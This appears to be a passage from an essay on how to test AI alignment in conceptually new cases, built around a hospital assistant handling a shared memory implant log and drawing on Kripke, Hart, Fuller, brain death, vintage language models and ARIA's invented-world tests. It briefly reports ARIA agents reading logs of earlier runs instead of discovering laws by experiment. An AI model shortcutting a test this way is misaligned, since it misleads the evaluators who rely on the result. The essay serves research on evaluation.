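The reconstruction shows that someone could build the concept of relative time from existing parts. But the people who chose the parts and rules already knew what conclusion the steps had to reach. Two of the three search programs the researchers tried rarely found the sequence without built-in hints. Lorentz had the formula for local time and still didn't conclude that time is relative.

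The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more radical version of the objection. He argued that if learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, you must already have the concept to state the hypothesis, so learning can never increase what a mind can express. Carey presents bootstrapping as an answer. A student can learn that density equals weight divided by volume when this means little more to them than "something equals something divided by something else". Working with pictures of boxes that contain different numbers of dots then gives the word "density" a meaning. If this is right, the student can use the word in a hypothesis before fully having the concept. Fodor could still reply that the student had the ability to form the concept from the start, but being able to form a concept later doesn't help with a decision that requires it now.

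The argument about recombination also proves too much, since it implies that no concept expressed in English is new to a model that knows the 26 letters. Such a model can still lack the concept of consent. So whether a concept is new depends on the parts we start from and on our purpose. For someone calculating storage costs, the implant's log is another file of a certain size, and it doesn't matter how many people share it.

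The problem with this reply is that an evaluator could make almost any case count as new by choosing a poor enough vocabulary, or as old by choosing a rich enough one. So the evaluator has to fix the vocabulary before anyone sees how the model performs.

Some recombinations are also harder than others. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on pairs of unrelated things. The models had to find a chain of associations between the two things, draw an analogy between them, or blend them into a new concept. In one successful blend, a model combined Adam Smith and bacteria into a "market colony", whose members coordinate through local signals without central control. The models did 10 to 16 percentage points worse on blends than on the other two tasks,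 often because they couldn't find an abstraction that covered both things. The 75 people who took the same test scored below nearly every model, and they also found blending hardest. Finding a new abstraction seems to be a different and harder step than connecting two ideas, even if both are recombination in some sense.

### Can anyone test for this?

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes testing for transformational creativity as an open and "potentially unsolvable" problem. It distinguishes interpolation and extrapolation from hyperpolation, which means going beyond the dimensions of the examples. One kind of test gives a learner examples in a space of $n$ dimensions and asks it to extend them to $n+1$. For example, a learner that has seen only circles might have to come up with a sphere. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone could design such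 tests systematically for everything AI is used for, because the designer must first find the extra dimension, which is itself a transformational task.

They also argue that language-model agents don't yet achieve transformational creativity, because the models work by predicting likely text. But if nobody knows how to test for this ability, its absence hasn't been shown. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, similarly call transformational creativity "still elusive", but they assign methods to Boden's categories mainly by their mechanisms, and describe these assignments as conceptual.

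An alignment test is easier to design because the model doesn't have to invent the concept. The evaluator can invent it, describe the implant, and see what the assistant does with the log. The evaluator can also use an existing concept and test a model whose training text predates it. Neither method can cover concepts that nobody has thought of, which may matter most once AI systems make discoveries faster than people can follow.

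### A working definition

A case is conceptually new if nobody can give an adequate description of it. A description is adequate for a decision if someone who has the concepts available in training can reach the decision from it without first drawing a new distinction. They may need a new rule, as with the two proxies, provided they can state it in categories they already have. Being far from the training data, being an unusual combination, or needing a new name doesn't make a case new in this sense.

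To apply the definition, an evaluator has to specify the decision and the training data. If the decision is who controls the log, the implant is new relative to the hospital's own examples, but it may not be new relative to everything a language model read in pretraining. It will also stop being new once the hospital has worked out what a shared record is and trained the assistant on some examples. The next pair of people with an implant will then be an ordinary held-out case.

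## Can current models work with concepts missing from their training?

An evaluator testing how an assistant treats the shared memory implant needs a model that lacks the concept of a shared record when the test starts but can grasp it during the test. If the model can't follow an explanation of the implant, releasing the log is a failure of capability and only weak evidence about alignment. If the model read long debates about shared records in pretraining, it may handle the log well, but the evaluator has only tested it on a familiar concept.

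A model can learn a new concept from someone else's definition, explanation or examples, or it can invent one, as Einstein did with the relativity of time. Inventing a concept may be much harder than learning it. Most schoolchildren can learn about gravity, but very few people could have come up with Newton's theory.

### Models that have read nothing recent

Large current models have read about nearly every concept an evaluator could easily name. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model pretending to live in 1928 might advise against buying shares without mentioning the crash of 1929.

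Another option is to disguise the concept. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, so that a model has to work out the solution instead of reciting it. This makes recall harder, but a model may still recognize the puzzle.

A vintage model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, is a cleaner solution. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented the largest one they knew of in *Introducing talkie* (April 2026). Talkie has 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

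Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on web pages. The twin did better on standard tests on average. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

The rest of the gap may come mostly from poor text quality rather than missing concepts. The twin controls for size and computation, but not for the many errors that scanning introduces into old text. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

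### Learning to program without having read about computers

Levine and colleagues showed a series of vintage models and their modern counterparts a few example Python functions, then gave them problems from HumanEval, a standard collection of short programming exercises. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples.

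In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a cipher function that shifts every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that shifts them back. It copied the first function but changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts a model could also find a one-character change by luck. Ciphers and subtraction are also much older than 1930, so the model mainly had to learn a notation. Even the idea of a program may have been in the training data, because Ada Lovelace described one for Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine in 1843.

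Talkie got much further with more training. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of agents doing software engineering, then tested it on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in Python projects. Talkie solved an average of 20 tasks (4.48%), while its modern twin solved about 26 (5.75%) after the same fine-tuning. Talkie's five runs ranged from 16 to 23 tasks, so the gap is small, and pretraining on text about computers seems to have given the twin only a modest advantage. But both scores are very low by the standards of current models, and easier tasks might show a larger difference.

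The experiment with a handful of examples is more relevant to an alignment test, because the implant would no longer be new to an assistant fine-tuned on thousands of logs.

### Facts that leaked in

These experiments assume that the later concepts are missing from the training data. Temporal leakage occurs when later text gets into a vintage model's training data, for instance because a document has the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases. Even so, an earlier, smaller Talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on such experiments, 张 (2026) writes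 that the "1930 model" could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues began Talkie's post-training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead of modern chat transcripts. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it, and they admit that such feedback makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this stage, one smaller version wrote in listicles. Such modern influence would be a bigger problem for a test of values than for a test of Python, because a modern judge can reward modern attitudes without supplying any modern facts.

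A common check for leakage measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events. If the model assigns probability $P$ to a description that is $B$ bytes long, its surprise in bits per byte is

$$-\frac{1}{B}\log_2 P.$$

A description of 100 bytes with a probability of $2^{-120}$ therefore scores 1.2. Levine and colleagues ran this check on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

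*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) combines this check with a recall test on 2,344 events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer doesn't rule one out, since a model can fail to recall text it was trained on. Measuring surprise can also mislead. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests models of classical Chinese, found that surprise rose for later years even in a model whose training collection contained the test history.

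Both checks test for knowledge of events, so they can miss a concept that leaked into the training data without it. For example, a misdated manual could teach a vintage model what a computer is without teaching it about anything that happened after 1930.

### Physics after 1900

Leakage matters even more if the aim is to see whether a model can invent a later concept by itself. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 to find out whether a model trained on 19th-century text could arrive at the ideas of modern physics. The version described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* has 3.29 billion parameters. Hla trained a base model on 22 billion tokens, continued training it on physics texts, and fine-tuned it for physics. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model had to reason about why 19th-century physics can't explain observations such as the photoelectric effect (light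 knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot objects, and radioactive decay.

The model scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation at step 385, its highest score in the training run. Choosing the best step by its test score tends to overstate a model's ability. A later version, v11, did better. When asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it failed most of the time, and usually imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

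Even the good answer is hard to credit fully to the model. Hla picked the few observations that turned out to matter and rewarded the model for reasoning about them, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves which puzzles were worth pursuing. Hla even gave the model the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The standard base model also "includes some post-1900 data", according to mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model card for a stricter version, so the model may have recalled the pulses from that data. The failures are weak evidence too, because the model has 3.29 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

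### Five worlds with invented laws

Evaluators can avoid historical leakage by testing models in invented worlds. In June 2026, the British research funding agency ARIA published such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* The test has five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five laws that differ completely from those on Earth, and ARIA keeps the details secret so that they don't end up in training data.

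Albert, the system that explores these worlds, is a group of language-model agents with different jobs. Each world has three to six instruments, which an Explorer tries out first. A Theorist reads the results and proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a Director chooses one, and a Technician carries out the experiment. A Chronicler condenses the records when they get too long. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory, which it must do within 24 hours.

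| World | Laws found with GPT-5.5 | Laws found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 | 2 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 in each | At most 3 in each |

If every world has exactly five laws, Albert found at most 18 of the 25 with GPT-5.5 and at most 16 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. No model found all the laws of ecology, genetics or physics. But scores had risen considerably over the previous six months, and better models are now available.

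ARIA scored models generously, running each one three times in each world and counting only the best run. If a model finds every law of a world in 30% of its runs, the chance that it does so at least once in three runs is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. Wrong laws aren't penalized, so a theory with five correct laws and ten false ones gets full marks. Partly correct laws get no credit, which makes the scoring somewhat stricter.

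Leakage was a problem even here. In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the laws by experiment. ARIA stopped this by isolating the runs from each other.

It is also unclear whether any of the laws requires a new concept. A law that heavy objects fall upwards would be new, but "heavy" and "upwards" are enough to state it. Still, Albert is good evidence that language models can use their own experiments to learn rules that contradict what they have read, because a model that could only repeat familiar physics would have found none of the laws.

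### The argument that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are structurally incapable of the kind of invention behind general relativity. The paper distinguishes three kinds of inference. Suppose a drug causes a rash. Deduction is applying that rule to predict a rash in a patient who takes the drug. Induction is inferring the rule from many patients who took the drug and developed a rash. Abduction is finding a possible explanation for a surprising observation, such as that a patient with a rash took the drug or has a disease that nobody has described yet. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't do the kind of abduction that produces new axioms.

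On this account, induction doesn't explain how Einstein arrived at general relativity, because hardly any data suggested that a new theory was needed. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction doesn't explain it either, because deduction needs premises to start from. Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions.

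Einstein reached one of those assumptions by imagining a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist drops seem to fall just as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks this "jump" depended on a physical sense of falling, which a model trained on text lacks. Models might acquire something similar in simulated worlds where they can act and see what happens.

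This argument relies heavily on one discovery, and it doesn't show that a language model couldn't make the jump. Other signals can exist even when surprising data is scarce. Zahavy says that Einstein was responding to a conflict between two theories, and that an AI could plausibly find this conflict by searching the literature for inconsistencies. It's also unclear why the jump would require physical experience of an elevator. People have written a great deal about elevators, falling and weightlessness, and Zahavy offers no experiment to show that this isn't enough.

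An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues provides some support for Zahavy's side. 张 reports that they gave an AI model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. It had apparently learned patterns in the orbits without finding the concept that unites them. A general language model that can reason and run its own experiments might do better than this specialized model.

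Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a direct test in February 2026, in which a model is trained on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. But Einstein had already published the equivalence principle, which relates gravity to acceleration, in 1907, so the 1911 training data could include it. The model could then pass by finding the right mathematics and equations, and Zahavy regards much of that work as deduction. To test whether a model can arrive at the equivalence principle on its own, the training data would have to end before 1907.

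In the Einstein Test, a more general protocol, a committee chooses a historical breakthrough that the system hasn't seen and gives the system the knowledge available before that breakthrough. Human assistants provide the results of any experiment that was feasible at the time. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it. The system would get some initial guidance about the period's unsolved problems, but this guidance should not highlight facts that only hindsight shows to be crucial. GPT-1900 received more help than this standard allows.

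### Did the new mathematics need new concepts?

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody had known, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat or slightly vary their training data. One of these results was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which people found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list using polynomials, such as

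$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. Here it equals 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, $(x, y) \mapsto (x - y^2, y)$, undoes the first. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The counterexample disproves this in three or more dimensions.

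Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the check takes very little time, but that a brute-force search would probably never have found the counterexample.

The old concepts "polynomial", "determinant" and "inverse" are enough to state the counterexample and check that it works. So under the working definition of conceptual novelty, whether the conjecture is true was not a conceptually new question. The search may still have required new ideas, but the finished counterexample is poor evidence of that.

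Better evidence that models can work with new concepts comes from May 2026, when an AI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to 张, Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions while solving the problem. But Mullainathan adds that the AI combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and doesn't think the result compares with Einstein's breakthrough.

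Neither result refutes Zahavy, who had already accepted that AI was getting good at proofs and suggested that invention in mathematics would need a different kind of simulation than invention in physics. But the small abstractions make "structurally incapable" sound too strong, unless they differ in kind from a new set of axioms. Nobody has a clear way to tell whether they do, and Boden's transformational creativity has the same problem.

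### What an alignment test needs

In an alignment test, the evaluator supplies the new concept, so the model mainly needs to be able to learn it from someone else. GPT-4o could already use invented expressions after reading their definitions, and Albert could learn some of its laws without anyone explaining them. So current models can probably understand many new concepts well enough to be tested on them, even if Zahavy is right that they can't invent a theory like Einstein's.

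It is harder to be sure that the concept is new to the model. The vintage models have the cleanest training data but are weak, while the strongest models were trained on almost everything available. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be years behind the assistants hospitals use today. An evaluator can use invented concepts to test the strongest models directly, but has to check that they aren't old concepts under new names.

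The ability to invent concepts matters more once the assistant is in use, because there may be nobody to explain the first implant log. To handle the log safely, the assistant would need to notice that its consent rule doesn't fit and ask someone at the hospital, but it wouldn't need a theory of shared memory. An AI system that does research could also form its own concept and act on it before anyone else understands it.

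## What fixes the right answer in a new kind of case?

When an evaluator gives the hospital assistant the log of a shared memory implant, the assistant may release it, refuse, or ask the staff a question. To mark the response, the evaluator needs an answer key, a judgement made before the test about which responses count as aligned. For ordinary requests, the key comes from the hospital's consent rule. But the people who wrote that rule assumed each record had one patient, and the implant has two, who disagree.

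Many principles fit any finite list of decisions, so the evaluator would have trouble working out which one the hospital has been following and applying it to the log.

### Plus, quus and grue

The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point with addition in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

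$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All your past answers fit both functions. Both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so according to the sceptic you should answer 5 if you want to keep using the word as before.

Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy, but the challenge is to find the fact about you that makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic even lets you remember everything and inspect your own mind perfectly. Having learned a general method, such as counting two heaps together, doesn't answer the sceptic, who can give "counting" a deviant meaning too. Being disposed to answer 125 doesn't either, because nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and the sceptic can move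 the break from 57 to one of those. Dispositions also include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call that a wrong sum, but a pure theory of dispositions would make it the right value of some other function.

The hospital's consent rule has the same problem in a less exotic form. Here are two principles that the hospital might have been following:

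| Request | Every patient whose record it is must consent | Any patient whose record it is may consent |
|---|---|---|
| One patient, who consents | Release | Release |
| One patient, who refuses | Refuse | Refuse |
| Two patients, who both consent | Release | Release |
| Two patients, one of whom objects | Refuse | Release |

When each record covers one patient, "every" and "any" give the same answer, so a million ordinary decisions would not distinguish the two principles. Unlike quus, either principle could be a sensible hospital policy.

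Nelson Goodman had earlier posed a similar puzzle about prediction. Call an object "grue" if someone first observes it before 2036 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2036 or later. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He thought we prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in so many past predictions. This doesn't help much with the log, since nobody has used either way of extending consent to shared records before.

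The puzzles also differ in whether observation can supply the answer key. In 2036 anyone can check the colour of a newly found emerald by looking at it, but nobody can tell who has authority over the implant by reading its log.

### Kripke's challenge for language models

A benchmark is a finite list of cases, so a high score on it does not show which rule a model has learned. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that this remains true with out-of-distribution cases, because they make the list of successes longer but still finite. They propose testing two abilities that they think a model needs to extend a rule: abstraction, which is replacing particular values with variables to get a general function, and recursion, which is applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output.

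The abstraction test used 214 school mathematics problems, each paired with a variant that has the same structure. In one, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first has to write the general formula, $(a-b-c)d$, and then apply its own formula to the variant, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, for a total of $3,485. Two sizes of the Qwen3 model scored 91.6% and 90.2% on the variants when asked directly. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%. With the largest numbers tested, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. The larger model had found the right formula for 191 problems, but it answered only 90 of those correctly with the largest numbers, compared with 181 with ordinary numbers.

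In the recursion test, the models were given an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to write out every step. The larger Qwen3 model got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums had a correct sequence of steps. In a separate experiment, a model fine-tuned on sums of up to 30 digits got 98.6% of such sums right, but only 13.6% when the numbers had 31 or 32 digits.

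These failures probably have little to do with quus. People also lose their place in a 35-digit sum, and nobody concludes that they meant something else by "plus". The models may have the right rule but apply it unreliably, like the person who forgets to carry. The tests are also finite, so even a perfect score would not answer Kripke's sceptic. They used older open models without a calculator, and Barman and colleagues accept that tools might extend the range of correct answers. The most useful finding for alignment is probably the 24 out of 90, because it shows how often a right answer can come without the stated procedure. An evaluator could similarly check the reasons the assistant gives for a refusal.

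Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic partly because everyone agrees on the right answer however long the numbers get. Kripke's response to the sceptic relies on such agreement. He holds that we say someone means addition by "plus" when their answers match the community's often enough, and that others correct them when they don't. Barman and colleagues point out that a model taking a test faces only a fixed record of past corrections, and in the case of the shared implant, the community hasn't begun correcting anyone yet.

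### Cases that a rule never settled

Kripke's sceptic attacks an answer that everyone already accepts, whereas the philosopher Friedrich Waismann was interested in cases that have no accepted answer. In a 1945 paper, he imagines a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and that isn't a defect of the word. Waismann called this feature of ordinary concepts open texture. As Margalit summarizes the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how to apply such a term in every possible situation, because we can't foresee every situation.

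*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The difference matters to an evaluator because it determines whether more research can settle the right answer. If the creature belongs to a known species and has an odd disease, a biologist can find the right word for it. If biologists know everything about the creature and still disagree about the word, more research won't help. Similarly, if the implant's log contained a hidden marker showing whose memory each entry was, case D might reduce to two ordinary records. As described, the log has no such marker, so learning more facts about the case wouldn't settle the answer.

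Lawyers have to decide such cases anyway. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it's unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concludes that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which grows with new inventions. A judge can't determine by logic whether a toy car counts as a vehicle. Someone "must take the responsibility of deciding", and the decision can still be better or worse depending on the social aims it serves.

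Hart also describes how judges can go wrong here by arbitrarily picking out some features of a standard case and treating them as the definition. A judge might then define a vehicle as anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. The form-checking assistant makes the same mistake when it picks out the signed form and the matching name from ordinary cases of consent and treats them as the definition of consent.

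In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. Suppose some residents want to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is undeniably a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train, and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but wasn't yet asleep. Fining only the man with the blanket seems faithful to the law, even though only the passenger slept.

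Ordinary usage settles some cases without any thought about a rule's purpose. A post on the law blog Balkinization (2008) defends Hart on this point, noting that people never call a stroller a vehicle, whatever a dictionary's definition might cover. So Fuller's view seems too strong if, as Schauer (2008) reads him in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, he insists that the words of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by themselves. In the hospital example, evaluators can mark most answers on cases A to C directly from the rule. But Fuller's truck shows why they should look beyond the words in case D. The log is officially a medical record and comes with a signed release, so an evaluator who looked only at the words might never notice that the case is open.

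### How a machine changed the question of death

Medicine has faced a real case of this kind. Until the middle of the 20th century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity always stopped within minutes of each other, so doctors didn't need to decide which of them defined death. Then the mechanical ventilator made it possible to keep air moving through the lungs of a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working. The heart doesn't need the brain to beat, so it could go on for days. Asking whether such a patient was alive or dead was a bit like asking whether the hospital's rule means "every" or "any".

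In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to show no response, even to pain, no movement, no reflexes, and no breathing during three minutes off the ventilator. The committee recommended a flat brain-wave recording as confirmation. Doctors had to rule out sedatives and low body temperature as causes and repeat the tests after at least 24 hours. If nothing had changed, they were to declare the patient dead before switching off the ventilator.

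The committee gave two practical reasons. Patients in this state were a burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and the old criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant only the previous December. So the committee did not claim to have discovered what "death" had always meant, though later defenders of brain death have tried to show that it fits the traditional concept.

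The definition of death is still disputed. Under a 1981 model law, which most American states have followed, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain", while British practice requires only the loss of brainstem function. Some patients who pass the usual tests for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hormones, so the tests don't quite match the law's wording. Some philosophers think the permanent loss of consciousness should be enough, and others think nobody is dead while their blood still circulates. In 2013 doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by brain criteria. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which allows religious objections to brain death, and she remained on a ventilator there until 2018. An attempt to revise the model law stalled in 2023 because its drafters couldn't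 agree.

An evaluator in 1950 who wanted to test a system's concept of death on such a patient would have had no good answer key. The patient would have been alive by the old signs and dead by the committee's later criteria, and some competent people still disagree about which answer is right after more than half a century of argument.

Philosophers of technology, among them Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr, now study such episodes as "conceptual disruption", which they divide into three kinds. In a gap, people have no suitable concept for the new thing. In an overlap, more than one concept seems to apply and they lead to different conclusions, as "alive" and "dead" did for the patient on the ventilator. In a misalignment, an existing concept applies, but using it no longer serves people's values. The log could involve any of these. There is a gap if the hospital has no concept of a shared record,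 an overlap if "medical record" and "part of a person" both fit, and a misalignment of "consent" if the rule clearly allows a release that nearly everyone finds outrageous. Each kind needs a different repair, and only in a misalignment would the old rule give the evaluator a definite answer, which would be wrong.

### The simplest continuation

The most obvious objection to quus is that adding is simpler than quadding. The philosopher David Lewis defended a version of this in 1983. Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that when a person's use of a word fits several, the word refers to the most natural one. He called quadding "worse by a disjunction" because it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones.

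The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections. The idea of a natural property comes from theories about the laws of nature, and it isn't obvious how it applies to mathematical functions. People also know what they mean by "plus" without working out which interpretation of their past behaviour is simplest. In a more recent version, James Shaw tries to avoid Lewis's metaphysics by using our everyday sense of which continuations are regular and uniform.

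Either version would work well for excluding absurd rules from an answer key. No evaluator needs to take seriously a quus-like consent rule that changed on Tuesdays, or for records with more than 57 pages. But "every patient must consent" and "any patient may consent" are equally short and equally uniform, so simplicity can't decide between them, and that is the choice that matters. Simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. "Release if the form is valid and the name matches" is arguably simpler than any rule about protecting people from unwanted disclosures.

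### The purpose of the rule

Following Fuller, we would ask what the consent rule is for. This quickly rules out the form-checker's reading, since the hospital wants forms only as evidence that somebody has agreed. It also explains why relatives mentioned in a family history don't have to sign.

But a rule can have several purposes that have always gone together before, much as the signs of death did. The consent rule protects patients from disclosures they don't want and gives them control over their own medical history. With one patient per record, these purposes never conflict. With the implant, protecting the person who objects means denying the other person control, so the evaluator has to rank the two purposes, which the hospital never had to do. One can usually describe a purpose more broadly ("respect patients") to cover the new case, but the broader description gives less guidance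 about what to do.

The rule's purpose still excludes some responses that simplicity would allow. To use it, the evaluator has to know why the hospital has the rule, which a list of past releases and refusals doesn't show.

### What people would want

Another approach is to ask what the people concerned would want if they thought about it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls predicting this the value generalization problem. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to show. De Font-Reaulx, for instance, values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run away from one. Let $V$ be a function that gives the value a person places on every outcome they care about, and $S$ the part of it that they manage to communicate. An AI system could learn a function $V'$ that agrees with $V$ everywhere on $S$ and still be wrong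 about everything else. This is Kripke's puzzle applied to values. Data about other people can help an AI system recommend music, but it can't help with outcomes that nobody has experienced, such as those of a new technology.

De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem is solvable because values have structure. We can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom most of us have never met, would also rather not find a scorpion in the bedroom, because we know that people value their health and know what scorpions do. The value of an outcome $o$ is whatever value it has in itself, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

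$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Suppose that catching flu is worth −100 to someone and avoiding it is worth 0. They believe a vaccine lowers their risk from 20% to 5%, and the needle itself is worth −1 to them. The impact of the vaccine is $-100 \times 0.05 - (-100 \times 0.20) = 15$, so its total value to them is 14. An AI system could predict this from the person's values and beliefs without ever having seen them encounter a vaccine. If it had stored only that they choose vaccines, without the reason, it couldn't infer that they would also want to avoid a colleague with flu.

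This should work for much of what is new. If releasing the log would let an employer read about someone's illness, we can predict from that person's existing values that they would object. It works less well when a new outcome matters in itself. Having another person's memories inside your own medical history might be unpleasant, precious or unimportant, and the formula needs a value for $r(o)$ that we can't infer from earlier choices. The formula also predicts only one person's values at a time. In case D, the whole difficulty is that two people want different things, and the evaluator may already know what each of them wants.

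An answer key must also specify which wishes count. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants to smoke only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help them do what they want or what they would want with better information. The informed wish seems preferable here, since people's first reactions to a device they have just heard of may soon change. But nobody can observe what someone would conclude after ideal reflection. The two wearers might reflect for years and still disagree, and the history of brain death gives no reason to expect them to converge.

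### Letting someone decide, and asking them

If the old rule contains no answer, someone with the authority to do so can make one, as Hart's account suggests. Hospitals already have ethics committees, with courts and legislatures above them. An evaluator can look up a decision by one of these bodies, which none of the other standards allows. But a legitimate decision can be unwise, and different legitimate bodies can reach opposite decisions, as California and New Jersey did about brain death. An evaluator therefore has to name the body whose decisions count.

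The larger drawback is that no committee has met when the first shared log arrives. If a committee later decides that any wearer may release the log, it would be strange to call an assistant misaligned for refusing on the first day, when there was no decision to follow. An evaluator could convene a panel in advance and use its verdict as the answer key, but the test would then partly measure whether the model can guess how that particular panel votes.

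The right response may instead be to notice that the rule doesn't settle the case and ask. The assistant would withhold the log, tell the hospital that two patients share it and disagree, and perhaps list the options. People who disagree about who should control the log could still agree that this was a good response, so the evaluator could put it in the answer key before anyone resolves the dispute. Waiting is also safer, because the hospital can still release the log later but can't take it back once a stranger has read it.

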